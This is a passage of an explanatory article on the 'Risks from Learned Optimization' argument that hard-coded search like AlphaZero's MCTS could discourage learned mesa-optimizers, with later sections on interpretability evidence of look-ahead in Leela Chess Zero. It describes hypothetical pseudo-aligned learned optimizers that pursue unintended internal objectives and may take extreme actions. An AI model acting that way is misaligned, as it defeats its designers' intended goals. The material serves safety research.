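# Hard-coded search as a way to avoid mesa-optimizers: the argument in "Risks from Learned Optimization"

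## Learned optimizers and built-in search

Hard-coded search is a proposed safety measure for machine-learning systems in which programmers write the search or planning algorithm by hand, and training shapes only the parts that the algorithm consults. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) suggests that this might reduce the pressure on the trained parts to become optimizers themselves, with goals that no programmer chose. It might also give programmers more control over what the system optimizes for. The paper's example is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), the look-ahead algorithm in DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero.

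The suggestion takes up two short paragraphs of a long paper, and it rests on a vocabulary that the paper introduced.

### Optimizers that come out of training

A learning algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the individual parameters of a neural network. Programmers pick an objective function, which scores how well the system does, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters until the scores are good. The resulting network usually does its job. Hubinger and colleagues were interested in the case where it also runs a search of its own.

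Hubinger and colleagues call a system an *optimizer* if it internally searches a space of options (outputs, plans, policies, strategies) for those that score high on an objective function that the system explicitly represents. Gradient descent, the standard learning algorithm, is an optimizer because it searches for parameter settings that do well on the training objective. A planning algorithm is one too. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it runs no search. A human designer did the searching earlier, by going through possible tools for holding water. Hubinger and colleagues think a network that classifies images is generally like the cap, in that it has been optimized but does not itself optimize.

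Suppose gradient descent produces a network that itself runs an optimization algorithm. The training process is then called the *base optimizer*, and the criterion it selects by is the *base objective*. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, the base objective is generally the expected reward. The trained network is a *mesa-optimizer* (according to the paper, "mesa" is Greek for "below" and so the opposite of "meta"). The term describes the kind of algorithm the network implements, not a separate agent inside it. The criterion the network uses to rank its own options is the *mesa-objective*. Programmers specify the base objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever internal criterion happened to produce good scores in training.

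"Risks from Learned Optimization" uses biological evolution as an analogy. Evolution selected organisms for genetic fitness and produced human brains that plan by other criteria. A person who decides not to have children may do well by those criteria despite having low genetic fitness. Hubinger and colleagues don't expect the analogy to hold up under close scrutiny, and they also illustrate the point with a maze example.

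Imagine an agent in training to reach doors, in mazes where every door happens to be red. The base objective is

$$O_{\text{base}} = 1 \text{ if the agent reaches a door, } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

On these mazes it gives exactly the same scores as

$$O_{\text{alt}} = 1 \text{ if the agent reaches something red, } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

In the new mazes, the doors are blue and some red objects aren't doors. If the agent goes to the blue doors, it is *robustly aligned*. If it gets lost, that is a more ordinary failure. If it navigates just as competently to the red objects, it was only *pseudo-aligned*, because its objective agreed with the base objective on the training data but not necessarily elsewhere.

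In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Hubinger gave a reason to define an optimizer by its internal workings, even though behavior is much easier to observe. He said that a network's behavior in training doesn't determine what it will do later. A network that searches for ways to meet an objective and one made of heuristics can give identical outputs on every training example, then behave differently in a new situation. He used another maze as an example, with a green arrow marking the exit. If the arrow moves to the middle of a larger maze, an agent that learned "get to the arrow" and one that learned "get to the end" head for different places, and no amount of data from the original mazes could have distinguished them. Which one training produces depends on how the training process favors some internal mechanisms over others. Defining optimizers by mechanism at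 least lets researchers ask how strong those biases are.

The definition is also hard to apply. Hubinger and colleagues concede that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition and that the insides of neural networks are hard to read, so it would be difficult to establish whether a trained network is a mesa-optimizer. This makes it harder to test whether hard-coded search works.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" raises two concerns about mesa-optimizers. The first is *unintended optimization*, in which a system runs a powerful optimization procedure that its programmers never meant it to have. Such a system might take extreme actions, far outside its intended job, in pursuit of its mesa-objective. The second is a failure of *inner alignment*, the problem of making the mesa-objective match the base objective. Even where a learned optimizer is acceptable, it could be optimizing for the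 wrong thing, and could then behave badly although the reward function was harmless. Inner alignment is separate from *outer alignment*, the problem of making the base objective capture what the programmers wanted, so a perfect reward function would solve only the outer problem.

The inner alignment problem would not arise if training could be kept from producing mesa-optimizers, so a simple architectural remedy is attractive. Hubinger and colleagues described their work as speculative and held in 2019 that existing systems did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers.

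### How AlphaZero searches and learns

Game-playing programs have combined a search function with an evaluation function since the earliest days of computer chess (Plaat, 2026, *Learning to Play*). The search looks ahead through possible moves, and the evaluation gives each position a number. Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had this design. Classical search tried every move, because a harmless-looking one can conceal an attack. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), introduced in 2006, samples moves and skips some by design, and it worked much better in Go.

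AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined MCTS with two neural networks: a policy network that proposed moves and a value network that predicted the winner. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used one network for both jobs (DeepMind, 2017) and learned purely by playing itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) then generalized the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* and called the result AlphaZero.

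AlphaZero's network takes a board position $s$ and returns a policy $p$ and a value $v$. The policy is a list of probabilities, one for each move. The value is a number estimating the result of the game, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

The search builds a tree whose root is the current position and whose branches are moves. For every branch it stores the number of visits so far, $N$; the average value of the positions it has examined beyond that branch, $Q$; and the network's probability for the move, $P$. One round of search, called a simulation, starts at the root and goes down the tree, choosing a branch at each position until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, give the selection rule, which AlphaZero inherited. Take the move $a$ with the highest

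$$Q(s,a) + c_{\text{puct}}\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

The left-hand term favors moves that have turned out well so far. The rest is an exploration bonus, which is large for moves that the policy output rates highly and the search has seldom visited, and shrinks as visits accumulate. The constant $c_{\text{puct}}$ sets the weight of this bonus. *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020), which describes a variant of the algorithm, uses a constant that starts at 2.5 and rises by only about 0.005 by the hundredth visit, so 2.5 is a reasonable value for an example.

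Say a position has two legal moves, and the search has passed through it 100 times. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Visits $N$ | Average value $Q$ | Policy output $P$ | Exploration bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move A | 80 | 0.50 | 0.6 | 2.5 × 0.6 × 10 / 81 = 0.19 | 0.69 |
| Move B | 20 | 0.30 | 0.4 | 2.5 × 0.4 × 10 / 21 = 0.48 | 0.78 |

The search picks B, although A has the higher average, because it has examined B much less. If both averages stayed the same, it would pick B six times in a row before B's bonus shrank enough for it to pick A again.

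When the simulation reaches a new position, the search adds that position to the tree and runs the network on it once. The policy output supplies the $P$ values for the new branches, and the value output supplies the evaluation. If the game is over at the new position, the search uses the actual score instead of an estimate. Older versions of MCTS evaluated a position by playing games out from it, partly at random, which is where "Monte Carlo" comes from. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero dropped those playouts.

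The search then carries the evaluation back up the same path, adding one to each visit count and updating each average. The evaluation's sign flips at every level because what is good for one player is bad for the other. In the example, B's 20 visits averaged 0.30, for a total of 6.0. If the new position is worth −0.12 to the player choosing between A and B, the total falls to 5.88 over 21 visits, and B's average drops to 0.28.

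In training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move. It then chose by visit count, since a move gets many visits only if it keeps looking good as the search continues. If move A ended with 600 visits and move B with 200, AlphaZero would play A with probability 0.75 during training and would always play A in a match.

Those visit counts also serve as training data. Let $\pi$ stand for the visit proportions (0.75 and 0.25 here) and $z$ for the final result of the game: −1, 0 or +1. Gradient descent adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce

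$$l = (z-v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The squared term penalizes a wrong prediction of the result. If the network valued the position at 0.2 and the player won, the penalty is 0.64. The middle term penalizes the policy output for differing from the visit proportions. It is about 0.61 at the network's original 0.6 and 0.4, and would fall to its minimum of about 0.56 at 0.75 and 0.25. The last term discourages large parameters. Training therefore teaches the policy output to predict, in a single pass, the visit proportions that 800 simulations would produce. The improved network makes the next search stronger, which produces better targets for further training. For chess, Silver and colleagues repeated this cycle over 44 million games.

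The search greatly increases playing strength. In the AlphaGo Zero experiments, Silver and colleagues rated the network at 3,055 on the Elo scale when it played its most probable move without search, and at 5,185 with search. For comparison, a 200-point gap corresponds to a 75% chance of winning for the stronger player.

The division between hand-written and learned parts is fairly clean:

| Part of AlphaZero | Origin |
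|---|---|
| Rules of the game: legal moves, resulting positions, final score | Written by hand |
| Selection formula, backup of values, choice of move by visit count | Written by hand |
| Training loss | Written by hand |
| Probabilities for moves (policy output) | Learned |
| Estimates of the result (value output) | Learned |

The policy output enters the search only through $P$ in the exploration bonus. The bonus in standard MCTS has no such term, as *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes* (2025) points out, so standard MCTS explores without any learned preference among moves. That preference matters a lot in AlphaZero. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports that AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6 of 1,000 games against the chess program Stockfish. AlphaZero examined about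 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million, and the paper suggests that AlphaZero made up the difference by using its network to concentrate on the most promising lines.

### The two passages in the paper

Section 2 of *Risks from Learned Optimization* is about the conditions under which training might produce a mesa-optimizer. In the first half, which covers the task, Hubinger and colleagues cite AlphaZero as evidence that some problems already require search when the system runs, in addition to the optimization used to train it. They describe AlphaZero as hard-coded Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) with learned heuristics.

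The proposal comes at the end of the second half, which covers the training process and network design. That half first lists several features that could make mesa-optimizers more likely, including large model capacity, a bias toward simple solutions, and memory that persists between steps. Its closing paragraph then offers hard-coded optimization, such as MCTS, as a possible way of "alleviating some of these issues", on the grounds that a system with strong built-in search has less need to learn its own.

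That paragraph describes a design in which the learned part provides only the objective function. AlphaZero doesn't quite fit. Its value output plays roughly that role, but its policy output also steers the search and is trained to imitate the search's results. An argument about networks that supply only an objective may not apply to a network that also steers the search.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" returns to hard-coded optimization in section 3, on inner alignment, at the start of its discussion of how the training process affects pseudo-alignment. The aim in section 2 was to keep mesa-optimizers from appearing, but here the hope is that programmers could specify or train the objective directly if they wrote the search themselves. The example is now a system that learns to predict its reward and plans with those predictions, rather than MCTS.

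In this second passage, Hubinger and colleagues use the term "mesa-optimizer" somewhat loosely, applying it to the trained part of such a system even though the optimization algorithm is hand-written. By their own definition, a mesa-optimizer is a learned algorithm that is itself an optimizer. Elsewhere they are stricter, describing TreeQN, a game-playing network with a tree search built into its architecture, as an optimizer "by design" and noting that another network might learn a similar algorithm without anyone building it in. On the strict usage, AlphaZero as a whole is an optimizer by design, and its network is a mesa-optimizer only if training has produced a further search inside the network.

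## Why built-in search might reduce the pressure toward learned search

The preventive argument treats search as a quantity of work. If a hard problem requires a certain amount and programmers have already supplied some of it, training has less reason to produce a network that supplies the rest. In the paragraph on hard-coded optimization, Hubinger and colleagues give only the end of this reasoning. The beginning is in their discussion of how tasks differ. Put together, it runs:

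1. Reaching a given level of performance takes some minimum amount of optimization power.
2. Either the training process or the trained model, as it runs, can supply that power.
3. In diverse environments, it pays better to supply it at run time.
4. Hard-coded search supplies optimization power at run time.
5. So the learned part needs to supply less of its own.

*Optimization power* measures how far a process narrows a space of options, with one bit for each halving. Suppose 8 of 1,024 possible policies play a game well enough. Narrowing the space to those 8 takes seven halvings, or 7 bits. After only 5 bits, 32 candidates would be left, and at least 24 of them would be bad. This is why Hubinger and colleagues hypothesize that doing well at a task requires a minimum amount of optimization power. The measure is awkward for gradient descent, which moves through a continuous space of parameters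 without halving anything. A commenter on the Alignment Forum, where Hubinger and colleagues also posted this part of the paper in 2019, suggested counting bits by the share of parameter space that does at least as well as the trained model. A share of 1 in 1,024 would be 10 bits.

Training can apply this power by tuning a network until it contains good heuristics, rules of thumb that lead straight from a situation to an action. Alternatively, the trained model can compare possible actions each time it runs. In 2019 most models took far more compute to train than to run, and Hubinger and colleagues thought it was generally better to do most of the work during training. They considered chess, Go and shogi exceptions because these games can branch into so many different positions. A search only has to find a good move for the current position, while training has to find heuristics that work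 in every position that might come up.

Hubinger and colleagues make this argument tentatively, writing that hard-coded search "might" reduce the benefit of mesa-optimizers. In this section of the paper, they chose theoretical considerations over concrete examples because they expected mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, and thought that inducing it in an existing system would probably take an artificial setup. The proposal is also hard to check because "optimizer" lacks a precise definition.

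### The toy model

Hubinger and colleagues sketch the third premise with a formula:

$$x^{*} = \operatorname{arg\,max}_x \; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

- $N$ is the number of different situations in the environment, each of which requires a completely different policy.
- $P$ is the optimization power of the whole training process, in bits. It should be roughly proportional to the number of training steps.
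- $x$ is the number of bits that the trained model applies for itself in each situation.
- $f(x)$ is the number of bits that training must spend to produce a model capable of this.
- $x^{*}$ is the value of $x$ that gives the largest total.

Training has $P - f(x)$ bits left for tuning the model's policy. It must divide them among all $N$ situations, because tuning for one doesn't help in another. But the model can apply all $x$ bits of its own search in each situation.

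The paper gives no numbers. For example, if $P = 10{,}000$ and $f(x) = x^2$, each extra bit of inner search is harder to build than the last. The total is then largest at $x = N/2$, up to a ceiling of $x = 100$, where building the search uses up all of $P$.

| Situations $N$ | Best $x$ | Tuning per situation | Total bits | Total with no inner search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
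| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |

With 10 situations, inner search is hardly worth building. With 100 it adds a quarter to the total, and with 200 it doubles it.

Hubinger and colleagues say that the model makes many questionable simplifying assumptions. The value of $N$ depends on how one divides an environment into situations, and finite computing power limits $x$. The most criticized assumption on the forum was that $f(x)$ doesn't depend on $N$, which Hubinger and colleagues had justified by saying that optimization is a general algorithm that looks the same everywhere. A commenter called this "blatantly false", because efficient search relies on knowledge of the domain. For example, finding the longest path through a network of points is hard in general but easy if the connections have directions and never form a loop. The reply was that $f(x)$ does vary with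 the environment but the amount of optimization needed varies more, though the commenter's intuition was the opposite.

The result depends heavily on how the optimization power needed to build inner search changes with diversity. If it grows in proportion to the number of situations $N$, so that $f(x) = Nx^2/100$, the best $x$ is 50 for both 10 and 100 situations. Beyond 400 situations, the best $x$ falls because training no longer has enough optimization power to reach 50. Under this assumption, more diversity doesn't increase the pressure toward learned search.

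### Adding built-in search to the model

The formula has no term for hard-coded search, so the final step of the argument goes beyond it. A natural extension, which is not in the paper, is to let $h$ stand for the bits that built-in search contributes in each situation:

$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x + h$$

If training maximizes this total, built-in search doesn't affect inner search. It adds the same $h$ whatever $x$ is, so with 100 situations and $h = 25$, the best $x$ is still 50 and the total rises from 125 to 150.

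Now suppose that training needs to reach only 125 bits. Without built-in search, only $x = 50$ is enough. With $h = 25$, $x = 0$ is also enough, since tuning supplies 100 bits and built-in search the other 25. Inner search is then unnecessary, but it still reduces the training needed, from all 10,000 bits with $x = 0$ to 7,500 with $x = 50$. A training process that tends toward the adequate solution using the fewest bits of training would therefore still build the inner search. On that assumption, $x$ begins to fall only when $h$ passes 75, and reaches zero only when built-in search supplies the full 125 bits.

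Another way to restore the conclusion is to combine diminishing returns with a penalty on inner search. Suppose performance is worth 100 times the natural logarithm of the total bits, and each bit of inner search carries a penalty of 0.4. The best $x$ is then about 26 without built-in search, about 22 with $h = 25$, and zero from $h = 150$ on. The numbers are arbitrary, but the direction of the effect doesn't depend on them. As the built-in search gets stronger, another bit of inner search adds less value, and eventually it adds less than the penalty subtracts.

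Programmers could penalize running time, which Hubinger and colleagues hypothesize would disfavor mesa-optimizers because training would favor heuristics worked out in advance. On AXRP, Hubinger compared a search with a lookup table that gives the same answers. The search takes up far less space than the table, which has to list every answer, but it is slower because it goes through the options each time. Hubinger agreed that selecting for shallow networks, which have few steps in which to refine a plan, would also work against search. Hard-coded search might make a shallow network practical by recovering some of the playing strength that a deeper one would have provided.

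The two kinds of search could also compete for the same limited run time. If AlphaZero's network took ten times as long to run because it did its own search, there would be time for only 80 simulations per move in training instead of 800. But programmers make this trade-off when they choose the network's size. Gradient descent then works on a network of fixed size, and one pass through that network takes the same time whether it contains a search or a set of heuristics.

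AlphaZero's training doesn't clearly meet any of these conditions. Its loss doesn't account for the search that will follow the network's output, and it keeps rewarding improvement after the output is good enough. Better built-in search doesn't lower the standard for the policy output, because the policy is trained to match the search's results. The argument fits better with the design in the paper's paragraph, where the learned part supplies only an objective, provided that training evaluates the system as a whole.

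### Whether heuristics are enough

The pressure toward learned search may be weak even without built-in search. In the 2019 forum discussion, a commenter argued that a very large bundle of learned heuristics could play chess well, given enough model capacity and training. AlphaZero's network would probably still be very good without its search, and a larger network would be better still. The commenter also noted that AlphaZero's search relies on a perfect simulator, the rules of the game. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which played the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II, did well without this kind of search. Search generalizes only if the system can tell what its options are, what they lead to and how good the results would be, and a learned search might get any of these wrong.

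One of the paper's authors replied that AlphaZero without its search was, as far as they knew, about as strong as an International Master, which is not superhuman. They suspected that the network was already doing some search internally and would have to do more to match the full system. They saw the difference as a matter of degree, because heuristics do fairly well and adding optimization keeps improving on them.

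The commenter stood by the stronger claim that heuristics alone could reach any level of performance. Someone else replied with a game designed to make heuristics fail. Two players start with an empty string and take turns adding an "A" or a "B". After each turn, the string is replaced by its SHA-256 hash, a standard function's scrambling of the input into 256 seemingly random bits. The first player wins if the first bit is 1 after ten turns. The scrambling leaves no pattern that a heuristic could use, but a computer can easily try all 1,024 sequences of moves. This version can also be memorized, because a player has to choose in only 1,023 positions. A one-player version prevents memorization by starting from a random string.

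The commenter agreed and restricted the claim to "realistic" tasks, but couldn't define them. So the counterexample refutes the universal claim but is only weak evidence about ordinary tasks, which are full of the regularities that a hash function destroys. Chess and Go lie somewhere in between. In the AlphaGo Zero experiments, search added more than 2,000 Elo points to the raw network, so the heuristics that training had found by then fell far short of the whole system. A larger network might have narrowed the gap.

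Even the skeptical commenter expected the best chess program, at any given level of computing power, to have a small hard-coded search on top of its heuristics. If so, building in a search doesn't reduce performance, at least where programmers can write down the rules. It would also do less to prevent learned search, because the underlying heuristics would not have become a search anyway.

### Whether gradient descent favors inner search

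Compression is Hubinger and colleagues' second reason to expect learned search. Training tends to favor simple models, and a search is a compact way to encode a complicated policy. In their example, a general procedure for solving mazes has a shorter description than a list of every turn in one long maze. A training process that strongly favored short descriptions might therefore find a program that could solve any maze, even with only one to train on. Hard-coded search might weaken this pressure too, since a network that can call on a search doesn't need to encode one.

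In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022), Ivan Vendrov disputed the premise. If running time doesn't matter, the shortest program for a task is often a search. Vendrov's example is bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order. It is probably the shortest sorting program, but it is too slow to be practical. Gradient descent works within fixed limits on computation and memory, which Vendrov illustrates with 50 serial steps, 100 million multiply-adds per step and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. A search inside the network would use computation and memory that could go to a better policy. Vendrov makes an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as randomized mazes, where there may be no more efficient alternative to search.

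Vendrov suggests that the preference for using explicit search to optimize simple, brittle objectives comes from human programmers, and that this preference is the source of much of the danger. If he is right, a network trained end to end might be safer than one with a hard-coded search around it.

John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022) answered on August 15 in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*. He thought skeptics were picturing search as generating whole plans and discarding the bad ones, which is wasteful. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store instead looks for a free slot in a busy calendar, then picks a store near wherever they'll be. A general way to produce heuristics is to ignore most of a problem's constraints, solve the easier problem that remains, and use the answer as a guide. Search also breaks problems into smaller ones, so a single procedure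 that accepts any goal can be reused. Wentworth expected training to favor such a procedure because it can do a lot but has a short description.

In the comments, Vendrov accepted much of this and moved substantially toward expecting networks to learn something like A*, a route-finding algorithm that uses estimates of the remaining distance to decide where to look. He thought the point about smaller problems applied only to recurrent networks, which reuse the same computation over many steps. He still rejected the compression argument, because standard training with weight decay favors small parameter values, which in his view isn't the same as favoring short descriptions. Lucius Bushnaq replied with unpublished mathematical hints that the two might be roughly equivalent, and Vendrov said this would change his mind.

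Wentworth's picture is also a problem for the fourth premise. MCTS in AlphaZero searches over legal moves. A network might benefit from a different kind of search, such as looking first for a way to trap the queen and then for moves that would do it. Hubinger made the similar point on AXRP that the learned parts of a system like AlphaZero might still contain mesa-optimizers if the hard-coded search isn't the kind the problem requires. The paper's own example includes the same condition, since it specifies optimization "relevant for the task".

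Some of this disagreement is about the word "search". Vendrov counted a process as search to the extent that it evaluates many candidates before choosing one, while Wentworth meant general problem-solving, so they could disagree about whether the same network searches. In the comments on his post, Vendrov guessed that AlphaZero's policy network does not search, though he was unsure because it is trained to imitate a search process. Another commenter, using a broader definition, thought it was probably the clearest case of search among existing systems. *Searching for Search* concludes that researchers don't yet know what "search" is and have very little idea which algorithms to expect networks to learn.

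*clarifying mesa optimization* takes a middle position, predicting a messy stack of heuristics with some search-like abilities rather than a clean structure like MCTS. If training produces this, a network can have some inner search without a distinct search component. Hard-coded search might then take over the long calculations but still leave the network with some shorter look-ahead of its own, which researchers can test for.

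## Whether networks trained with built-in search still learn to look ahead

In a forum discussion of AlphaGo, one commenter suspected that its neural network did not contain a second planner, while conceding that nobody could rule it out. AlphaGo already had a planner, Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), so there seemed to be no reason for training to produce another. The commenter also doubted that this type of network could do anything so complicated. Another commenter replied that a value network trained to predict the results of games played with MCTS would be more likely to do some search itself, and the first commenter accepted this.

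The reply fits some versions of AlphaGo better than others. The version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 had a value network that learned from games its policy network played against itself. Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero on games played with search.

### Search results as training targets

Built-in search has opposite effects on whether a network learns to look ahead. During play, the search can find a good move even if the network rates it badly, so looking ahead within the network is less necessary. In training, the network learns to predict the search's results, and any computation that improves those predictions, which could include looking ahead, lowers the loss.

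In an invented example, suppose a position has two legal moves, a quiet one and a sacrifice that wins a few moves later, and the search gives the sacrifice 90% of its visits. A network that relies on surface features might give the sacrifice a probability of 5%. The policy part of its loss would then be 2.70, compared with the minimum of 0.33 for a network that matched the search. The search finds the sacrifice despite the network's low probability, but that doesn't reduce the loss. To do better in unfamiliar positions, the network needs some way to tell which sacrifices work. It could learn patterns that usually accompany winning sacrifices, or it could calculate what happens next.

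The network does not soon catch up with its targets, because improving the network also improves the search that produces them. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that plans with a learned model of the game instead of hand-written rules. In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, MuZero's network played better with search than without it throughout training.

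*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) tested MuZero's uses of search separately. It compared variants on eight tasks, including Atari games, Sokoban and a small version of Go, with scores scaled so that random play was 0% and full MuZero was 100%. A variant that never looked more than one step ahead had a median score of 46.7%. Using full search to compute the training targets raised this to 68.5%, although the agent still chose its moves without search. Using search only to choose moves during training gave 66.7%, presumably because the network then learned from better play. Search therefore improved the network itself, through both the targets and the situations it trained on. But the study measured scores, and we can't tell from scores whether the better networks were looking ahead.

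*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) shows the transfer from search to network in more detail. It examined an AlphaZero-style agent at 21 points in its training on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. It tested the agent on patterns that Hex players teach to beginners, such as the bridge: two pieces with two empty cells between them, so that if the opponent fills one cell, the player can connect the pieces through the other. On boards where the agent had to complete a pattern to win, the agent with MCTS started passing the tests earlier in training than the policy output did on its own.

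This supports the imitation account, but it isn't evidence of look-ahead. A network that recognizes a bridge can give the right reply without calculating anything, because the pattern determines the reply.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When Search Teaches Style*, measured how much of a change to the search ends up in the network. They kept MCTS in every agent, with 32 simulations per move in the tests, and added a hand-written module that restricted the search to urgent tactical moves when there were any. In Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game, these moves included blocking the opponent's five. In Go, they were captures and rescues of threatened stones. The table gives the share of forced defenses the agents found.

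| Game | Trained without the module, tested without it | Trained with it, tested without it | Trained with it, tested with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gomoku | 13.8% | 26.3% | 100% |
| Go | 0.6% | 33.8% | 99.6% |

The network had learned some of the module's behavior, but not most of it. A module that only raised the probabilities of urgent moves had about the same effect on the network as one that excluded all other moves.

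The networks' learning also transferred poorly to new shapes. In a smaller Gomoku test, the agent trained with the module found 47 of 271 defenses of familiar kinds, while the agent trained without it found none. On unfamiliar shapes, the first agent found 67 of 1,500 defenses and the second found 48. In this experiment, imitating a search mostly taught the networks familiar patterns rather than a general method for finding defenses. These agents were weak (the Go agents had played only about 1,300 training games), so stronger networks might learn something more general.

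### Playing strength without search

Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network was only 89 Elo points below the complete program that beat Fan Hui. By the usual Elo formula, the network would win about three games in eight against that program. The version that beat Lee Sedol was 684 points above the network. *clarifying mesa optimization* puts the network's rating above the best human players' ratings, but the network's rating comes from a tournament that included only programs.

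The results in chess are similar. A bot using only the policy output of Leela Chess Zero, an engine built on the same principles as AlphaZero, reached ratings above 2,600 in fast games on the website Lichess. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) describe this as clearly below the best humans but far above most amateurs.

A network could earn ratings like these through many heuristics, internal look-ahead, or both, so Jenner and colleagues examined the network's internal computations.

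### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

*Learned look-ahead* means that a network represents likely future moves and uses them to choose its next one. Jenner and colleagues looked for it in a version of Leela's network with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. The network is a transformer, the type used in language models, and has a separate set of internal values, or activations, for each of the board's 64 squares.

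Leela's developers trained this network on the results of MCTS run with an earlier network, whereas Silver and colleagues trained AlphaZero in a loop with its own search. Jenner and colleagues consider the two objectives similar, since both reward a network for matching the output of a search. Leela is therefore a good test of whether imitating search can produce look-ahead, but it is weaker evidence about a network that learns while its own search is running.

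Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning first move. They kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela solved and a much smaller network did not, where simple heuristics were less likely to be enough. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate. The researchers count each player's turn as one move, so the checkmate is the third.

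The main experiment used *activation patching*. Jenner and colleagues made a small change to the board, such as adding a pawn, that spoiled the winning move but hardly affected the smaller network's output. They then ran Leela on the original board, but replaced one square's activations in one layer with those from the altered board. If this made Leela much less likely to choose the right move, the replaced activations had carried information needed to find it.

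In the tenth layer, patching the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the first move's destination and the altered square, the most influential other square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55. The network was therefore relying on information stored at the destination of a future move.

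Two further experiments traced where that information went. Attention heads carry information between squares, and one head in the twelfth layer often carried it from the third move's destination to the first move's. When Jenner and colleagues set that one connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million attention values, the log odds fell by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Other heads follow the movement patterns of particular pieces. When the researchers blocked the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the third move's destination, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested. This suggests that the network uses these heads to work out what the piece would do once it reached that square.

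Finally, Jenner and colleagues trained a *probe*, a small classifier that reads information from a network's activations. It was 92% accurate at identifying where the third move would land. The same kind of probe was only 15% accurate on a network with random parameters, so the probe wasn't solving the puzzles by itself.

The evidence is strong for these positions, but they are unusual. In 83% of them, compared with 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, typically because it captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were generally much weaker in the remaining puzzles, so Leela may do little look-ahead in quieter positions.

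### Look-ahead, search and mesa-optimization

Search compares alternatives, so following one promising line doesn't count as search. Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether Leela makes such comparisons. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested this in the same network, using 609 puzzles with two good lines that Leela gave roughly equal probability. Patching the third move of one line often made Leela more likely to start the other, as one would expect if the network weighs the later consequences of both.

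Cruz also found information in the network about the fifth and seventh moves, although a probe could read the seventh only weakly. Moves are counted across both players, so the seventh is the player's fourth. Some attention heads treated moves three, five and seven in similar ways, which suggests that the network reuses a mechanism at different depths. But the mechanism depended heavily on which squares the moves shared and on whether the line ended in checkmate. Cruz concludes that the experiments can't settle whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

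To count as a mesa-optimizer, the network would also need to represent an objective explicitly. Cruz's results suggest that the network compares lines, but they don't identify an internal score that decides the comparison.

Other evidence suggests that Leela's look-ahead doesn't always control its choice. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the same network would choose if its computation stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which an intermediate layer favored the right move but the final output favored another. The look-ahead still worked in these puzzles. A probe could identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles, and patching that move's destination square still had an unusually large effect.

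The later layers tended to replace sacrifices and other forcing moves with quieter ones. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations to put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. But the later layers are useful in ordinary play. As a Lichess bot, the full network was rated between about 2,100 and 2,300, at least 600 points higher than the version that stopped one layer earlier. The preference for safe moves seems to be a good general rule that fails in some tactical positions.

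Sandmann and colleagues also checked whether the training objective caused the forgetting. They ran Leela's self-play search on the forgotten puzzles, and on average it gave the right move 93.1% of its visits. A network that imitated the search perfectly would have solved nearly all of them. With enough search, the complete engine solves these puzzles, so here the hard-coded search corrects a decision that the network's own look-ahead failed to control.

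In 97.0% of the same puzzles, Leela's value output rated the position after the right move above the position after the move the policy chose. Those ratings weren't available when the policy chose, because getting them takes separate runs of the network on the two later positions. But they still count against describing the policy output as a straightforward optimizer of the network's value estimate. Look-ahead seems to be one of several influences on the output, which is closer to the mixture of heuristics and search-like abilities that *clarifying mesa optimization* predicted than to a small copy of MCTS.

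### Planning in networks trained without built-in search

The clearest evidence of learned planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets. The agent can't pull a box back, so a wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned from rewards, with no built-in search or hand-written model of the game. Its recurrent network repeats its computation three times before each action.

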